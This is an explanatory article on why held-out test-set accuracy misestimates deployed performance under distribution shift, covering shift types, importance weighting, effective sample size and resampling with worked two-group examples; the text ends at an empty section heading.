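# Why held-out test sets give noisy and misleading estimates of deployed performance under distribution shift

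## What a held-out test set estimates and how deployment differs

A held-out test set is a collection of cases with known answers that developers keep out of a machine-learning model's training and use afterwards to measure its performance. Developers usually pick these cases at random from the labelled data and use the model's average score on them to forecast how well it will do on new cases. Random selection makes the test cases resemble the training cases, but the cases the model is later used on often differ from both. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) points to medical-imaging models that underdiagnose some demographic groups and to clinical risk scores whose performance drops from one hospital to another.

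### The test average and its error bar

A model *f* takes an input *x*, such as an email or a set of patient measurements, and returns a prediction *f(x)*. Each input has a correct label *y*. A loss function measures how bad a prediction is. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use the simplest one, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A model's risk is its expected loss over a distribution of cases. With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the probability of an error, and accuracy is one minus the risk.

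Two distributions matter here. The test distribution P is the one that supplied the labelled held-out cases, and the deployment distribution Q is the distribution of cases the model meets in use. The model therefore has two accuracies:

$$A_P = \Pr_P[f(x) = y], \qquad A_Q = \Pr_Q[f(x) = y].$$

Anyone deciding whether to deploy the model wants the second. (Ulichney and Coston work with the expected loss under Q, which they call the target risk.) What the developer can compute is the average over *n* test cases from P:

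$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} 1[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The bias of an estimate is the difference between its average value, over many hypothetical repetitions, and the quantity being estimated. The test average is an unbiased estimate of accuracy under P. Each test case has probability $A_P$ of a right answer, so the average of *n* cases also has expected value $A_P$. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) notes that the estimate is also consistent, meaning that it converges on $A_P$ as the number of cases grows. Both properties require that nobody used the test cases to build or choose the model. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, lists overfitting through repeated use of the same test set as a separate concern. Such overfitting can happen even when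 P and Q are identical.

Any single test set will still miss $A_P$ by a little, because chance decides which cases land in it. The variance of the estimate measures this scatter, and the standard error is the square root of the variance. For right-or-wrong scores, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

$$SE = \sqrt{\hat{A}(1 - \hat{A})/n},$$

and a 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. Four times as many cases halve the standard error.

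Even this error bar can be too narrow. The formula treats the cases as independent, but many tests include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. Miller computed the standard error both ways for DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The simple formula gave 0.44 points, while adjusting for the grouping gave 1.34, about three times as much.

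The interval also depends on which population it refers to. NIST's *New Report*, a summary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed list of questions in a published test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes the random variation from choosing the questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the notation above, the wider population of similar questions is still P, so neither interval accounts for Q.

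### A score far outside its own error bar

Suppose a model is 70% accurate on cases from one group and 90% accurate on all others. The group is rare in the test data but common in deployment.

| | Share of P | Share of Q | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 2% | 40% | 70% |
| All others | 98% | 60% | 90% |

Expected accuracy on the test set is 0.02 × 70 + 0.98 × 90 = 89.6%. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error is 0.97 points, so a typical 95% interval runs from about 87.7% to 91.5%. Accuracy in deployment is 0.40 × 70 + 0.60 × 90 = 82.0%, which is 7.6 points, or nearly eight standard errors, below the expected test score. The same model is equally accurate on each group in both settings, so the drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of groups.

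Collecting more test data from the same source does not help. With 100,000 cases the standard error falls to about 0.1 points and the interval shrinks to roughly 89.4% to 89.8%, while deployed accuracy stays at 82.0%. The developer is now very sure of a number that has little to do with deployment. The expected squared error of the test average, taken as an estimate of deployed accuracy, splits into two parts:

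$$E[(\hat{A} - A_Q)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(\hat{A}) + (A_P - A_Q)^2.$$

The sample size affects only the first part. In the example, the square root of the total is 7.66 points with 1,000 cases and 7.60 with 100,000, so labelling 100 times as many cases reduces it by only 0.06 points.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of language models, in which testers send harmful requests and count the harmful replies. A test can have enough prompts to detect a given rate of harm and still mislead if those prompts do not represent deployment. The paper compares two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. It represents each prompt as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then measures the distances between the resulting sets of points.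 The benchmark prompts occupy a narrow region, separate from ordinary traffic. The two benchmarks are about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from that traffic (0.014 to 0.020), so a tester cannot assume that together they stand in for Q. Because the chats represent only ordinary use, the distance from the benchmarks to real users' deliberate attacks, which matter most for claims about catastrophic risk, remains unknown.

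Nor does a distance between two sets of inputs convert into points of accuracy. For a change in the mix of groups, the gap is

$$A_Q - A_P = \sum_g (q_g - p_g)\, a_g,$$

where $p_g$ and $q_g$ are the shares of group *g* under P and Q, and $a_g$ is the model's accuracy on it. With two groups this reduces to the change in the group's share times the difference in accuracy: 0.38 × (70 − 90) = −7.6 points. If the model were equally accurate on both groups, the mix could change completely and the test score would still be right. Van Breugel and colleagues write that under a shift test performance is "trivially" a poor measure of real-world performance. That goes a little too far. The shift has to favour cases on which the model does better or worse than average.

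Deployment can also have a larger share of easy cases than the test set. If the two columns of shares in the table were swapped, so that the group made up 40% of the test set and 2% of deployment, the test score would be about 82% for a model that is 89.6% accurate in use. Developers create a similar mismatch on purpose when they fill a test set with difficult cases, which helps them find faults but makes the score a poor forecast of average performance. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* treats the choice between typical inputs and deliberate probes for failure as dependent on the purpose of the evaluation, which seems right.

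### The kinds of shift

Statisticians studied unrepresentative samples long before machine learning researchers did. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) describes studies from the 1970s that tried to predict women's wages from data on women in work. Working women differed from other women in age, education and number of children, and the predictions did not hold for the whole population.

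The term "covariate shift" (a covariate is an input variable) comes from Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which deals with situations, such as sample surveys, where the observed inputs follow a different distribution from the population's. In the 2009 collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues use the broader term "dataset shift" for any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and labels between development and use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found this general idea under half a dozen other labels, including "fracture points" and "changing environments". They also found one definition of covariate shift that required exactly the change that others ruled out.

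**Covariate shift** now usually means that the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes while the relation between input and label, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. In the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book, Amos Storkey gives the example of using a person's recent smoking habits to predict whether they will develop lung cancer in the next five years. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk that goes with a given habit.

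In **label shift**, which older work calls prior probability shift, the labels change in frequency but the inputs that go with each label stay the same. Storkey's example is a spam filter. If the filter correctly classifies 95% of spam and 99% of genuine mail, its accuracy is 98.2% when spam makes up 20% of the mail and 96.2% when it makes up 70%, though no individual message has become harder to classify. According to Moreno-Torres and colleagues, covariate shift suits problems where the inputs cause the label, as smoking causes cancer, while label shift suits problems where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms.

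Under **concept shift**, the relationship between inputs and labels changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting news articles into local and world news. Even if the articles are the same, which ones count as local depends on where the newspaper is, so some labels in a test set made for one city are wrong for a newspaper in another.

**Subpopulation shift** is a change in the proportions of the groups or sources in the data, while each group stays the same, as in the two-group example. Storkey calls it source component shift and suspects it may be the most common form of shift. His example is a product that several factories make, in proportions that depend on each retailer's supply chain. If the inputs record the factory, a change in these proportions is a covariate shift. If they don't, and one factory's products fail more often than identical-looking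 ones from another, the failure rate for a given *x* changes with the proportions, and this looks like concept shift to the analyst.

A real shift can involve more than one of these types, as when the inputs and their relation to the labels change together. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such combinations were rarer than shifts of a single type, and so hard that they considered them impossible to solve. Researchers have since worked on this combination, and Ulichney and Coston cite examples from 2013 and 2026.

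### Shift before the test and shift after it

Much of this literature studies a different pair of distributions from P and Q. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "test" to mean the environment in which people will use the classifier, and they are concerned with the shift from the training data to that environment, which makes the model worse. A shift from the held-out test data to deployment instead makes the measurement of the model's performance wrong. The two shifts often occur together and are easy to confuse.

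Distribution shift can make a model perform poorly and can make its test score misleading, and an example from Kouw and Loog helps to separate these two problems. They predict heart disease from age and cholesterol in patients from hospitals in Budapest and Long Beach, California. The two groups differ in age, and a classifier trained on the Budapest patients fits the Californian ones poorly. Suppose its developers test it on held-out Budapest patients and then deploy it in Long Beach. The model would do badly there, but the test score would not show it. Testing on labelled patients from Long Beach would make the score right without improving the model. If the developers instead trained and deployed the model in Long Beach but tested it in Budapest, it would suit its users, but the score would still be unreliable.

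The first of these arrangements is the usual one, because a random split gives the test set the same distribution as the training data. The most common cases in the test set are then also the ones the model saw most in training, while cases that become more common only in deployment tend to be ones it handles worse. This probably explains why test scores are more often too high than too low, as van Breugel and colleagues report, although both are mathematically possible.

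### Overlap

Correcting a test score for a shift depends first on overlap, the condition that every kind of case found under Q can also occur under P. Ulichney and Coston use a slightly stronger condition, that the ratio of a case's probability in the deployment population to its probability in the source of the labelled data has a finite upper bound.

Overlap fails in ordinary situations. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then meets only cartoons. A test set held out from the photographs contains no cartoons, so reweighting its results cannot give the accuracy on cartoons. Past decisions can also make overlap fail. A lender observes repayment only for the applicants it approved, a problem that Ulichney and Coston discuss as selective labels. They have to assume that every kind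 of applicant had some chance of approval, because the lender's records contain no repayment outcomes for any kind it always refused.

The assumption of covariate shift offers little protection by itself when the two input distributions do not overlap. In the closing chapter of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book, Shai Ben-David gives the example of a sample in which every label is 1 and a later sample in which every label is 0. Both can obey a single fixed rule if the first came entirely from the region where the rule gives 1 and the second from the region where it gives 0. The first sample is then useless as a guide to the second, even though the relation of label to input has not changed.

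Overlap holds in the two-group example. A case from the group is 0.40/0.02 = 20 times as likely under Q as under P, and any other case is about 0.6 times as likely, so Ulichney and Coston's ceiling is 20. A developer who knows both sets of shares can remove the 7.6-point bias by reweighting the test cases to match deployment, but the estimate will be noisier because only about 20 of the 1,000 cases come from the group.

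## Theory: why reweighting and resampling make the estimate noisy

Reweighting the two-group example means counting each case from the underrepresented group 20 times and each of the other cases 0.61 times. The corrected score is right on average, but a test set with a different 20 or so cases from the underrepresented group would give a noticeably different score.

### The weighted estimate and its variance

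The importance weight of an input is the ratio of its frequency in deployment to its frequency in the test data, and the importance-weighted estimate of accuracy multiplies each right answer by its weight before averaging:

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}, \qquad \hat{A}_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,1[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

Let *a(x)* be the probability that the model is right on input *x*. Under covariate shift this probability is the same in both settings, so

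$$E_P[\hat{A}_w] = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,a(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,a(x) = A_Q.$$

The test frequencies cancel, so with correct weights the estimate is unbiased however far P is from Q. The same cancellation works under label shift if each case gets the weight *q(y)/p(y)*. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation Under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses this form.

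The argument needs overlap because the sum runs only over inputs that can occur in the test data. Suppose a tenth of deployment cases are of a kind the test set cannot contain. They add nothing to the weighted average of right answers, so the estimate in effect counts the model as wrong on all of them. If the developer instead averages the errors and subtracts the result from 100%, the missing cases add no errors, so the estimate in effect counts the model as right on all of them.

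The variance follows from the usual formula for an average of independent terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{A}_w) = \frac{1}{n}\left(E_P\big[w^2\, 1[f(x)=y]\big] - A_Q^2\right).$$

The squared weight makes the estimate noisy. A case with weight 20 counts as 400 in the average of *w²*. Such cases are a twentieth as common in the test data as in deployment, which cancels only one of the two factors of 20.

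A useful comparison is with *n* labelled cases from deployment itself. Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017), in *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation Under Sample Selection Bias*, work out the difference. For a loss ℓ, weighting adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\,E_Q\big[\ell^2\,(w - 1)\big]$$

to the variance. This is positive when the model makes its errors on cases that are rarer in the test set than in deployment, and it can be negative when the errors fall mostly on cases that the test set over-represents. In the two-group example the group has both the higher error rate and the large weight. The variance per case rises from 0.15 to 2.40, and with 1,000 cases the standard error is 4.9 points. That is for the weighted error rate. If the developer weights the right answers instead, the standard error is 7.3 points.

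### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Precision depends on whether the developer counts right answers or mistakes, because the weights average 1 only in expectation. Suppose the test set contains 26 cases from the group instead of 20, which is ordinary chance variation, and the model's accuracy on each group is exactly as expected. The weighted count of right answers then gives an accuracy of 90.1%. The extra cases have raised the estimated accuracy by eight points, even though the model does worse on cases of that kind.

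Dividing by the sum of the weights, instead of by *n*, fixes this:

$$\tilde{A}_w = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,1[f(x_i)=y_i]}{\sum_i w(x_i)}.$$

With 26 cases from the group, this self-normalised estimate is 80.7%. It always lies between 0 and 100%, it gives the same answer whether the developer counts successes or failures, and it needs the weights only up to a constant factor. Its error is

$$\tilde{A}_w - A_Q = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,(1[f(x_i)=y_i] - A_Q)}{\sum_i w(x_i)}.$$

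In a large sample the denominator is close to *n*, which leads to the approximation that Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, gives for the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{A}_w) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,E_P\big[w^2\,(1[f(x)=y] - A_Q)^2\big].$$

For the two groups, the expectation is 1.83, so the standard error is about 4.3 points. The group with 20 test cases accounts for 98% of the variance. A simpler calculation using only that group gives nearly the same standard error. Its accuracy of 70%, measured on 20 cases, has a standard error of 10.2 points, and multiplying this by the group's 40% share of deployment gives 4.1 points.

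The ratio is slightly biased because its denominator is random too. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) note in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that this bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so its square soon becomes negligible compared with the variance, though it may matter in small samples. They add that neither version always has the lower variance.

Kouw and colleagues also reduce the noise with a control variate. The weights should average 1, but with 26 cases from the group they average 1.12, so the developer knows the direction of the chance error and can subtract a multiple of the excess from the estimate. The best multiple is the covariance of the weighted loss with the weight, divided by the variance of the weight. Using it multiplies the estimate's variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the weighted loss and the weight. In the two-group example,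 this lowers the standard error to 4.1 points, about the lowest that any method relying on 20 cases from the group can reach.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size expresses the loss of precision as a number of cases:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Owen derives the effective sample size, *n*<sub>eff</sub>, by treating the weights as fixed and giving every outcome the same variance σ². The weighted average then has variance σ²/*n*<sub>eff</sub>, the same as an ordinary average of *n*<sub>eff</sub> cases. The effective size is *n* when the weights are equal and 1 when one case has all the weight.

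In a large sample the average weight is close to 1, and the formula becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{E_P[w^2]} = \frac{n}{1 + \mathrm{Var}_P(w)} = \frac{n}{1 + \chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)}.$$

The variance of the weights equals the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, because both are the average of (*w* − 1)² under P. For the two groups it is 0.38²/0.02 + 0.38²/0.98 = 7.37, so the effective size is 1,000/8.37, or about 120 cases. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) proves that the effective fraction of the sample converges to exp(−*D*₂), where *D*₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2. This is the same result, since *D*₂ is the logarithm of *E*<sub>P</sub>[*w*²].

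Survey statisticians studied this problem first. A pollster who has too few young respondents gives each of them extra weight, which makes the estimate less precise. In 1965 Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" for the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling plan divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Kish's formula for unequal weights is *n*Σ*w*²/(Σ*w*)², and dividing the sample size by it gives *n*<sub>eff</sub>. The design effect in the two-group example is 8.37.

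Applying the rule to the two groups gives a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18/120), or 3.5 points, when the better approximation above is 4.3. The gap comes from the assumption that every outcome has the same variance. Kish's formula suits weights that are "haphazard", meaning unrelated to the outcomes, and here they are related: the large weights belong to the group on which the model is right only 70% of the time, so its results scatter more than those of a group at 90%. Elvira and colleagues trace the usual derivation to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong and find the exact place where this information disappears. The derivation drops the term

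$$E_Q\big[(w - E_Q[w])\,(1[f(x)=y] - A_Q)^2\big],$$

which is positive when large weights go with scattered outcomes. In the example it is 0.60. The rule keeps 1.24 of the 1.83. Measured by the original definition, as the number of deployment cases that would give the same precision, the 1,000 test cases are worth about 81, not 120.

Elvira and colleagues also object that the rule can never give less than 1, so it cannot reveal an estimate with infinite variance. It can never give more than *n*, although a weighted sample is sometimes more informative than a direct one. And it gives one number for a set of weights, when the same weighted sample may be good for estimating one quantity and useless for another. They doubt that the rule is even a reasonable approximation. That seems too harsh for a test set, because the rule needs no labels, and a developer can use it to find out that a planned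 correction is hopeless before paying for any. A low value is a reliable warning, but a high value does not guarantee a good estimate, as Elvira and Martino (2021) observe in *Advances in Importance Sampling*.

### Weighted cross-validation

Developers with little data often use cross-validation instead of a single held-out set. They split the data into parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Cross-validation has the same weakness as a held-out test set because it measures performance on data like the training data.

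Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each left-out loss by its importance weight. Their proof covers leaving out one case at a time. The left-out case is independent of the model trained on the other *n* − 1, so the cancellation above applies, and the estimate's expected value is exactly the deployed risk of a model trained on *n* − 1 cases. They call the estimate "almost unbiased" because the deployed model will be trained on all *n*. The proof holds for any loss function, type of model or training method.

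They tested the idea by fitting a straight line to noisy points from a curve. The 150 training inputs centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the later inputs centred on 2, with a standard deviation of 0.25. They used cross-validation to choose how strongly to weight the training cases. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average squared error on the later inputs was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version. The best possible choice of weighting gave 0.069. By the large-sample formula, the effective size of these 150 cases is only about 10, so a very noisy estimate can still be good enough to choose between settings when the alternative is badly biased.

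The results on real data were less striking. Sugiyama and colleagues tested weighted cross-validation on 14 sets of brain recordings from five people. A classifier had to detect which of two movements the person was preparing, and the signals drifted between sessions. Weighted cross-validation led to a lower error rate than ordinary cross-validation in three sets and the same rate in the other 11. The three gains were between 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points on 112 test trials, or one or two trials each. Sugiyama and colleagues caution that an unbiased estimate does not ensure good choices, because the estimate also has variance.

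To study when that variance does harm, Kouw and colleagues simulated 100,000 data sets of 50 labelled cases each and used weighted cross-validation to set a classifier's regularisation, a penalty on complexity. Adding the control variate made almost no difference across all the data sets. But in the 10% with the most variable weights, ordinary weighting led to much worse classifiers, and the control variate prevented most of the damage.

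### Guarantees for a finite sample

A standard error describes typical misses. In 2010 Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, asked how large a miss one can rule out. Write *R*<sub>Q</sub> for the model's risk in deployment, *R̂*<sub>w</sub> for its weighted estimate and *M* for the largest possible weight. For a fixed model whose loss lies between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

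$$R_Q \le \hat{R}_w + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,E_P[w^2]\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The largest weight, *M*, appears in a term that shrinks like 1/*n*, and the second moment of the weights appears in a term that shrinks like 1/√*n*. With enough data the second term dominates, so the effective sample size is again *n*/*E*<sub>P</sub>[*w*²]. In a cruder bound, which Cortes and colleagues derive from Hoeffding's inequality, the whole margin is proportional to *M*.

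For the two groups, with 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the formula puts the true error rate up to 26 points above the estimate, compared with 8 points without shift. The cruder bound gives 86 points, which is useless. Even 26 points is far more than a margin based on the standard error, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible pattern of errors.

Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the weighted estimate's error. If the models under consideration include one that is wrong on every example, then, under mild conditions, there is a fixed positive probability that the estimate for at least one model is off by √((*E*<sub>P</sub>[*w*²] − 1)/4*n*) or more. This is because the always-wrong model has a true error rate of 100%, but its weighted error rate is the average weight, which varies from sample to sample with a standard error of 8.6 points in the two-group example. The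 self-normalised estimate would get that model exactly right, because it divides by the sum of the weights instead of *n*.

In many problems the weights have no upper limit. Cortes and colleagues show that a guarantee is still possible if the weights' second moment is finite, but in their simplest version the margin of error shrinks like *n*<sup>−3/8</sup>, so halving it takes more than six times as many cases instead of the usual four. If inputs follow normal distributions, the second moment is finite only when the standard deviation of the test inputs is more than 0.71 times that of the deployment inputs. In one of their examples, both distributions centre on zero, but deployment is ten times as spread out. The few test points far from the centre then have enormous weights. The largest weight grows almost in proportion to the sample size, so collecting more data does not stop a handful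 of cases from dominating the estimate.

### Rejection sampling and resampling

Some developers would rather have an ordinary test set than a list of weights. Rejection sampling produces one by throwing cases away:

1. Find *M*, the largest value that the weight can take.
2. For each test case, draw a random number *u* between 0 and 1.
3. Keep the case if *u* is at most *w(x)/M*, and discard it otherwise.
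4. Compute the plain average over the cases that remain.

The probability that an input *x* appears in the test data and is kept is *p(x)* × *q(x)*/(*Mp(x)*) = *q(x)*/*M*. This is proportional to *q(x)*, so the kept cases follow the deployment distribution. Summing over all inputs gives 1/*M*, the share of cases kept, so the developer keeps about *n/M* of *n* cases.

The expected number of test examples that rejection sampling keeps is never more than the effective sample size of the weighted estimate, because *E*<sub>P</sub>[*w*²], which equals the average weight in deployment, cannot exceed the largest weight. Whiteley's *Monte Carlo Methods* sets out the textbook form of the procedure, which draws again after each rejection. A simulation can keep drawing indefinitely, but a test set has a limited number of examples.

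In the two-group example *M* is 20. Resampling keeps every case from the group and each of the others with probability 0.61/20, or about 3%. This leaves about 50 cases in the right proportions, 20 from the group and 30 others. The developer has discarded about 950 labelled cases, and the standard error of an accuracy of 82% on the remaining 50 is 5.4 points, which is larger than weighting would have given.

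Rejection does have the advantage of needing fewer labels. Under covariate shift, the weights depend only on the inputs, so a developer can run the procedure on unlabelled cases and pay to label only the 50 it keeps.

When the weights have no upper limit, there is no *M* and the procedure has no exact form. The obvious substitute is the largest weight in the sample. Suppose a single input is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 in the test data and 2 in deployment. The largest of 10,000 test inputs will typically be near 3.8 and have a weight of about 270. Using that weight as *M* leaves fewer than 40 cases, none of them above 3.8, where about 4% of deployment inputs lie. The expected number of cases kept equals one divided by the largest normalised weight, which Elvira and Martino mention as an alternative measure of effective size.

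A developer can also resample with replacement, drawing 1,000 cases from the test set with probabilities proportional to their weights. About 400 of the draws come from the group, but they repeat only about 20 different cases. The standard error is 4.4 points, slightly worse than with weights because resampling adds randomness. The effective-size formula would give 1,000, since all the weights are now equal. Elvira and colleagues list this failure to account for duplicates among the formula's faults.

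### The two-group example after correction

The table compares the methods on 1,000 cases. The last column gives the root mean squared error, which combines bias and standard error. All three are in percentage points.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain test average | 89.6% | 0.97 | 7.7 |
| Weighted right answers, divided by *n* | 82.0% | 7.3 | 7.3 |
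| Weighted errors, divided by *n* | 82.0% | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Self-normalised weights | 82.0% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Weights with a control variate | 82.0% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Resampling with replacement | 82.0% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Rejection sampling | 82.0% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 labelled deployment cases | 82.0% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Correction is worth doing here, but it leaves the developer with an imprecise estimate. A 95% interval around the self-normalised estimate typically runs from about 74% to 90%, which includes the uncorrected estimate of 89.6%. The developer would need almost 20,000 test cases to reduce the standard error to that of the plain average, 0.97 points.

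The bias of the plain average is 7.6 points at any sample size, while the variance of the weighted estimate grows as the sample shrinks. Their total errors are equal at about 300 cases. With fewer cases, the plain average has the lower total error, even though the developer knows the exact weights.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes two compromises between no weighting and full weighting: raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, and replacing *p(x)* in the denominator with a mixture of *p(x)* and *q(x)*, which limits how large the weights can get. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues instead move estimated weights back towards 1 when data are scarce. In the two-group example, moving the weights three quarters of the way from 1 to their correct values gives a bias of 1.9 points and a standard error of 3.3, for a total error of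 3.8, which is lower than with full correction. But choosing the right fraction requires some idea of the size of the bias, which depends on the deployed accuracy the developer is trying to find. Limiting the weights can also make results worse, as it did for the classifiers in a training experiment where Cortes and colleagues capped the largest 1% of weights. They expect capping to help less when the large weights are real rather than products of estimation error.

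### How fast the effective sample shrinks

A shift in a continuous input shows how quickly the cost grows. Let the input be normal with standard deviation 1 in both settings, with mean 0 in the test data and mean *d* in deployment. Dividing one density by the other gives

$$w(x) = e^{dx - d^2/2}, \qquad E_P[w^2] = e^{-d^2}\,E_P[e^{2dx}] = e^{-d^2}\,e^{2d^2} = e^{d^2},$$

because the average of *e*<sup>tx</sup> for a standard normal *x* is *e*<sup>t²/2</sup>. The effective fraction of the sample is therefore exp(−*d*²).

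| Shift *d*, in standard deviations | Fraction left | Effective size of 10,000 cases | Cases needed for an effective size of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 7,788 | 128 |
| 1 | 37% | 3,679 | 272 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 183 | 5,460 |
| 3 | 0.012% | 1.2 | 810,000 |

The estimate is still usable after a shift of one standard deviation, but a shift of three makes it far too noisy. Half of all deployment inputs then lie above 3, a region that holds only about 13 of the 10,000 test cases. The overlap condition still holds, since a normal distribution gives some probability to every value, but that is not much use when the test set contains almost none of the relevant cases.

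The bottom row may overstate the problem. Variance depends heavily on extremely rare, extremely large weights, and at a shift of three the inputs that contribute most to the second moment lie near 6, where a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly have no cases. Owen cites a 2015 result by Chatterjee and Diaconis, who use average absolute error instead and find that the necessary sample size is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. Here that is exp(*d*²/2), or about 90 for a shift of three. Much smaller samples very probably give poor results, but the theorem guarantees 95% reliability only for samples trillions of times larger, so it doesn't settle how many cases are enough. Without cases near 6, a standard error calculated from the observed weights can also mislead a developer.

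Several small shifts can reduce the effective sample size as much as one large shift. When features are independent, their weights multiply, and so do their effective fractions. Twenty independent features that each shift by half a standard deviation have a combined *d*² of 20 × 0.25 = 5, so 10,000 test cases are worth only 10,000 × exp(−5), or about 67. Any one of these shifts alone would leave nearly 7,800. Differences in spread compound in the same way. If every test feature has a standard deviation 20% larger than in deployment, a single feature reduces the effective sample size by only 5%, but 100 independent features reduce it from 10,000 to about 74.

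Correlation between features changes these figures greatly. If every pair of the twenty features has a correlation of 0.5 and all of them shift in the same direction, about 6,200 effective cases remain, because the twenty shifts are largely the same shift. If half the features shift up and half shift down, against the correlation, less than one effective case remains.

Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding a feature to the weights never increases the limiting effective fraction, whatever the distributions. They recommend selecting features, or compressing them into fewer dimensions, before weighting. This is sensible when the discarded features are unrelated to the model's errors. Otherwise, leaving them out brings back part of the bias the weights were meant to remove. Label shift avoids much of the difficulty because its weights take only one value per class, however many features the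 inputs have. For the spam filter from the previous section, where spam rises from 20% to 70% of the mail, the weights are 3.5 and 0.375, and 1,000 test messages have an effective sample size of about 390.

### When the tester can choose the test distribution

These formulas come from importance sampling, a simulation technique first used to make estimates less noisy. Elvira and Martino date that first use to 1950, for estimating the probability that nuclear particles penetrate a shield. The person running a simulation can choose a P that reduces the noise, but a developer with a finished test set has to accept the P that produced it.

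Owen gives the example of a software project with ten tasks, some of which cannot start until others finish. The tasks take random times, the project lasts about 18 days on average, and Owen wants the probability that it takes more than 70. Plain simulation produced 2 such projects in 10,000, so Owen made long delays more common in the simulation and used weights to correct for the change. Quadrupling the average length of every task worked badly, with one run out of 10,000 having 43% of the total weight and an effective sample size of 4.9. Quadrupling only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked very well. With 200,000 runs, the estimate was 0.000032, and its variance was about 1,200 times lower than plain simulation would have given. The effective sample size for those runs was only 7,470, which wrongly suggests that the weighting made the estimate worse. The effective-size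 formula doesn't take into account the quantity being estimated, and here the large weights fell on runs that finished within 70 days and added nothing to the total.

In theory, the ideal distribution for estimating an error rate picks each case in proportion to its frequency in deployment times its loss. With a 0-or-1 loss, that means drawing only cases that the model gets wrong. Every weighted term then equals the true error rate, so one case is enough. Nobody can build this sampler without already knowing the error rate, but it suggests favouring cases that are both common in deployment and likely to cause errors. Owen notes that for the self-normalised estimate, the best sampler for a rare event would produce that event half the time.

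A developer who can choose which cases to label gets much of this benefit without any theory of rare events. In the two-group example, labelling 500 cases from each group and weighting the results by the deployment proportions of 40% and 60% gives a standard error of 1.15 points. The standard error is 1.21 points for 1,000 cases drawn at random from deployment, and more than 4 points for the given test set, which has only about 20 cases from one of the groups.

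If the developer does not know which groups matter, including a small share of deployment data in the test set gives some protection against large weights. Owen describes "defensive mixtures", in which a fraction α of the sample comes from the distribution of interest. The denominator of the weight is then at least α*q*(*x*), so no weight can exceed 1/α. If a tenth of 10,000 labelled test cases come from deployment, the largest possible weight is 10, and the effective size stays at about 1,000 or more at any shift, including the three-standard-deviation shift that would otherwise leave roughly one case.

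## Theory: when the weights or the error bars are wrong

The standard errors in the previous section rely on exact knowledge of P, Q and the model's accuracy on each group. A developer has to estimate them from the sample, and after a large shift the sample often lacks the cases that make the estimate noisy. Suppose the test set in the two-group example has only 50 cases. There is a 36% chance that none of them comes from the rare group. If that happens, every case has the same weight, the self-normalised estimate comes out near 90%, and the effective sample size is 50, the maximum possible, even though the missing group makes up 40% of deployment.

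### How many cases a reweighted estimate needs

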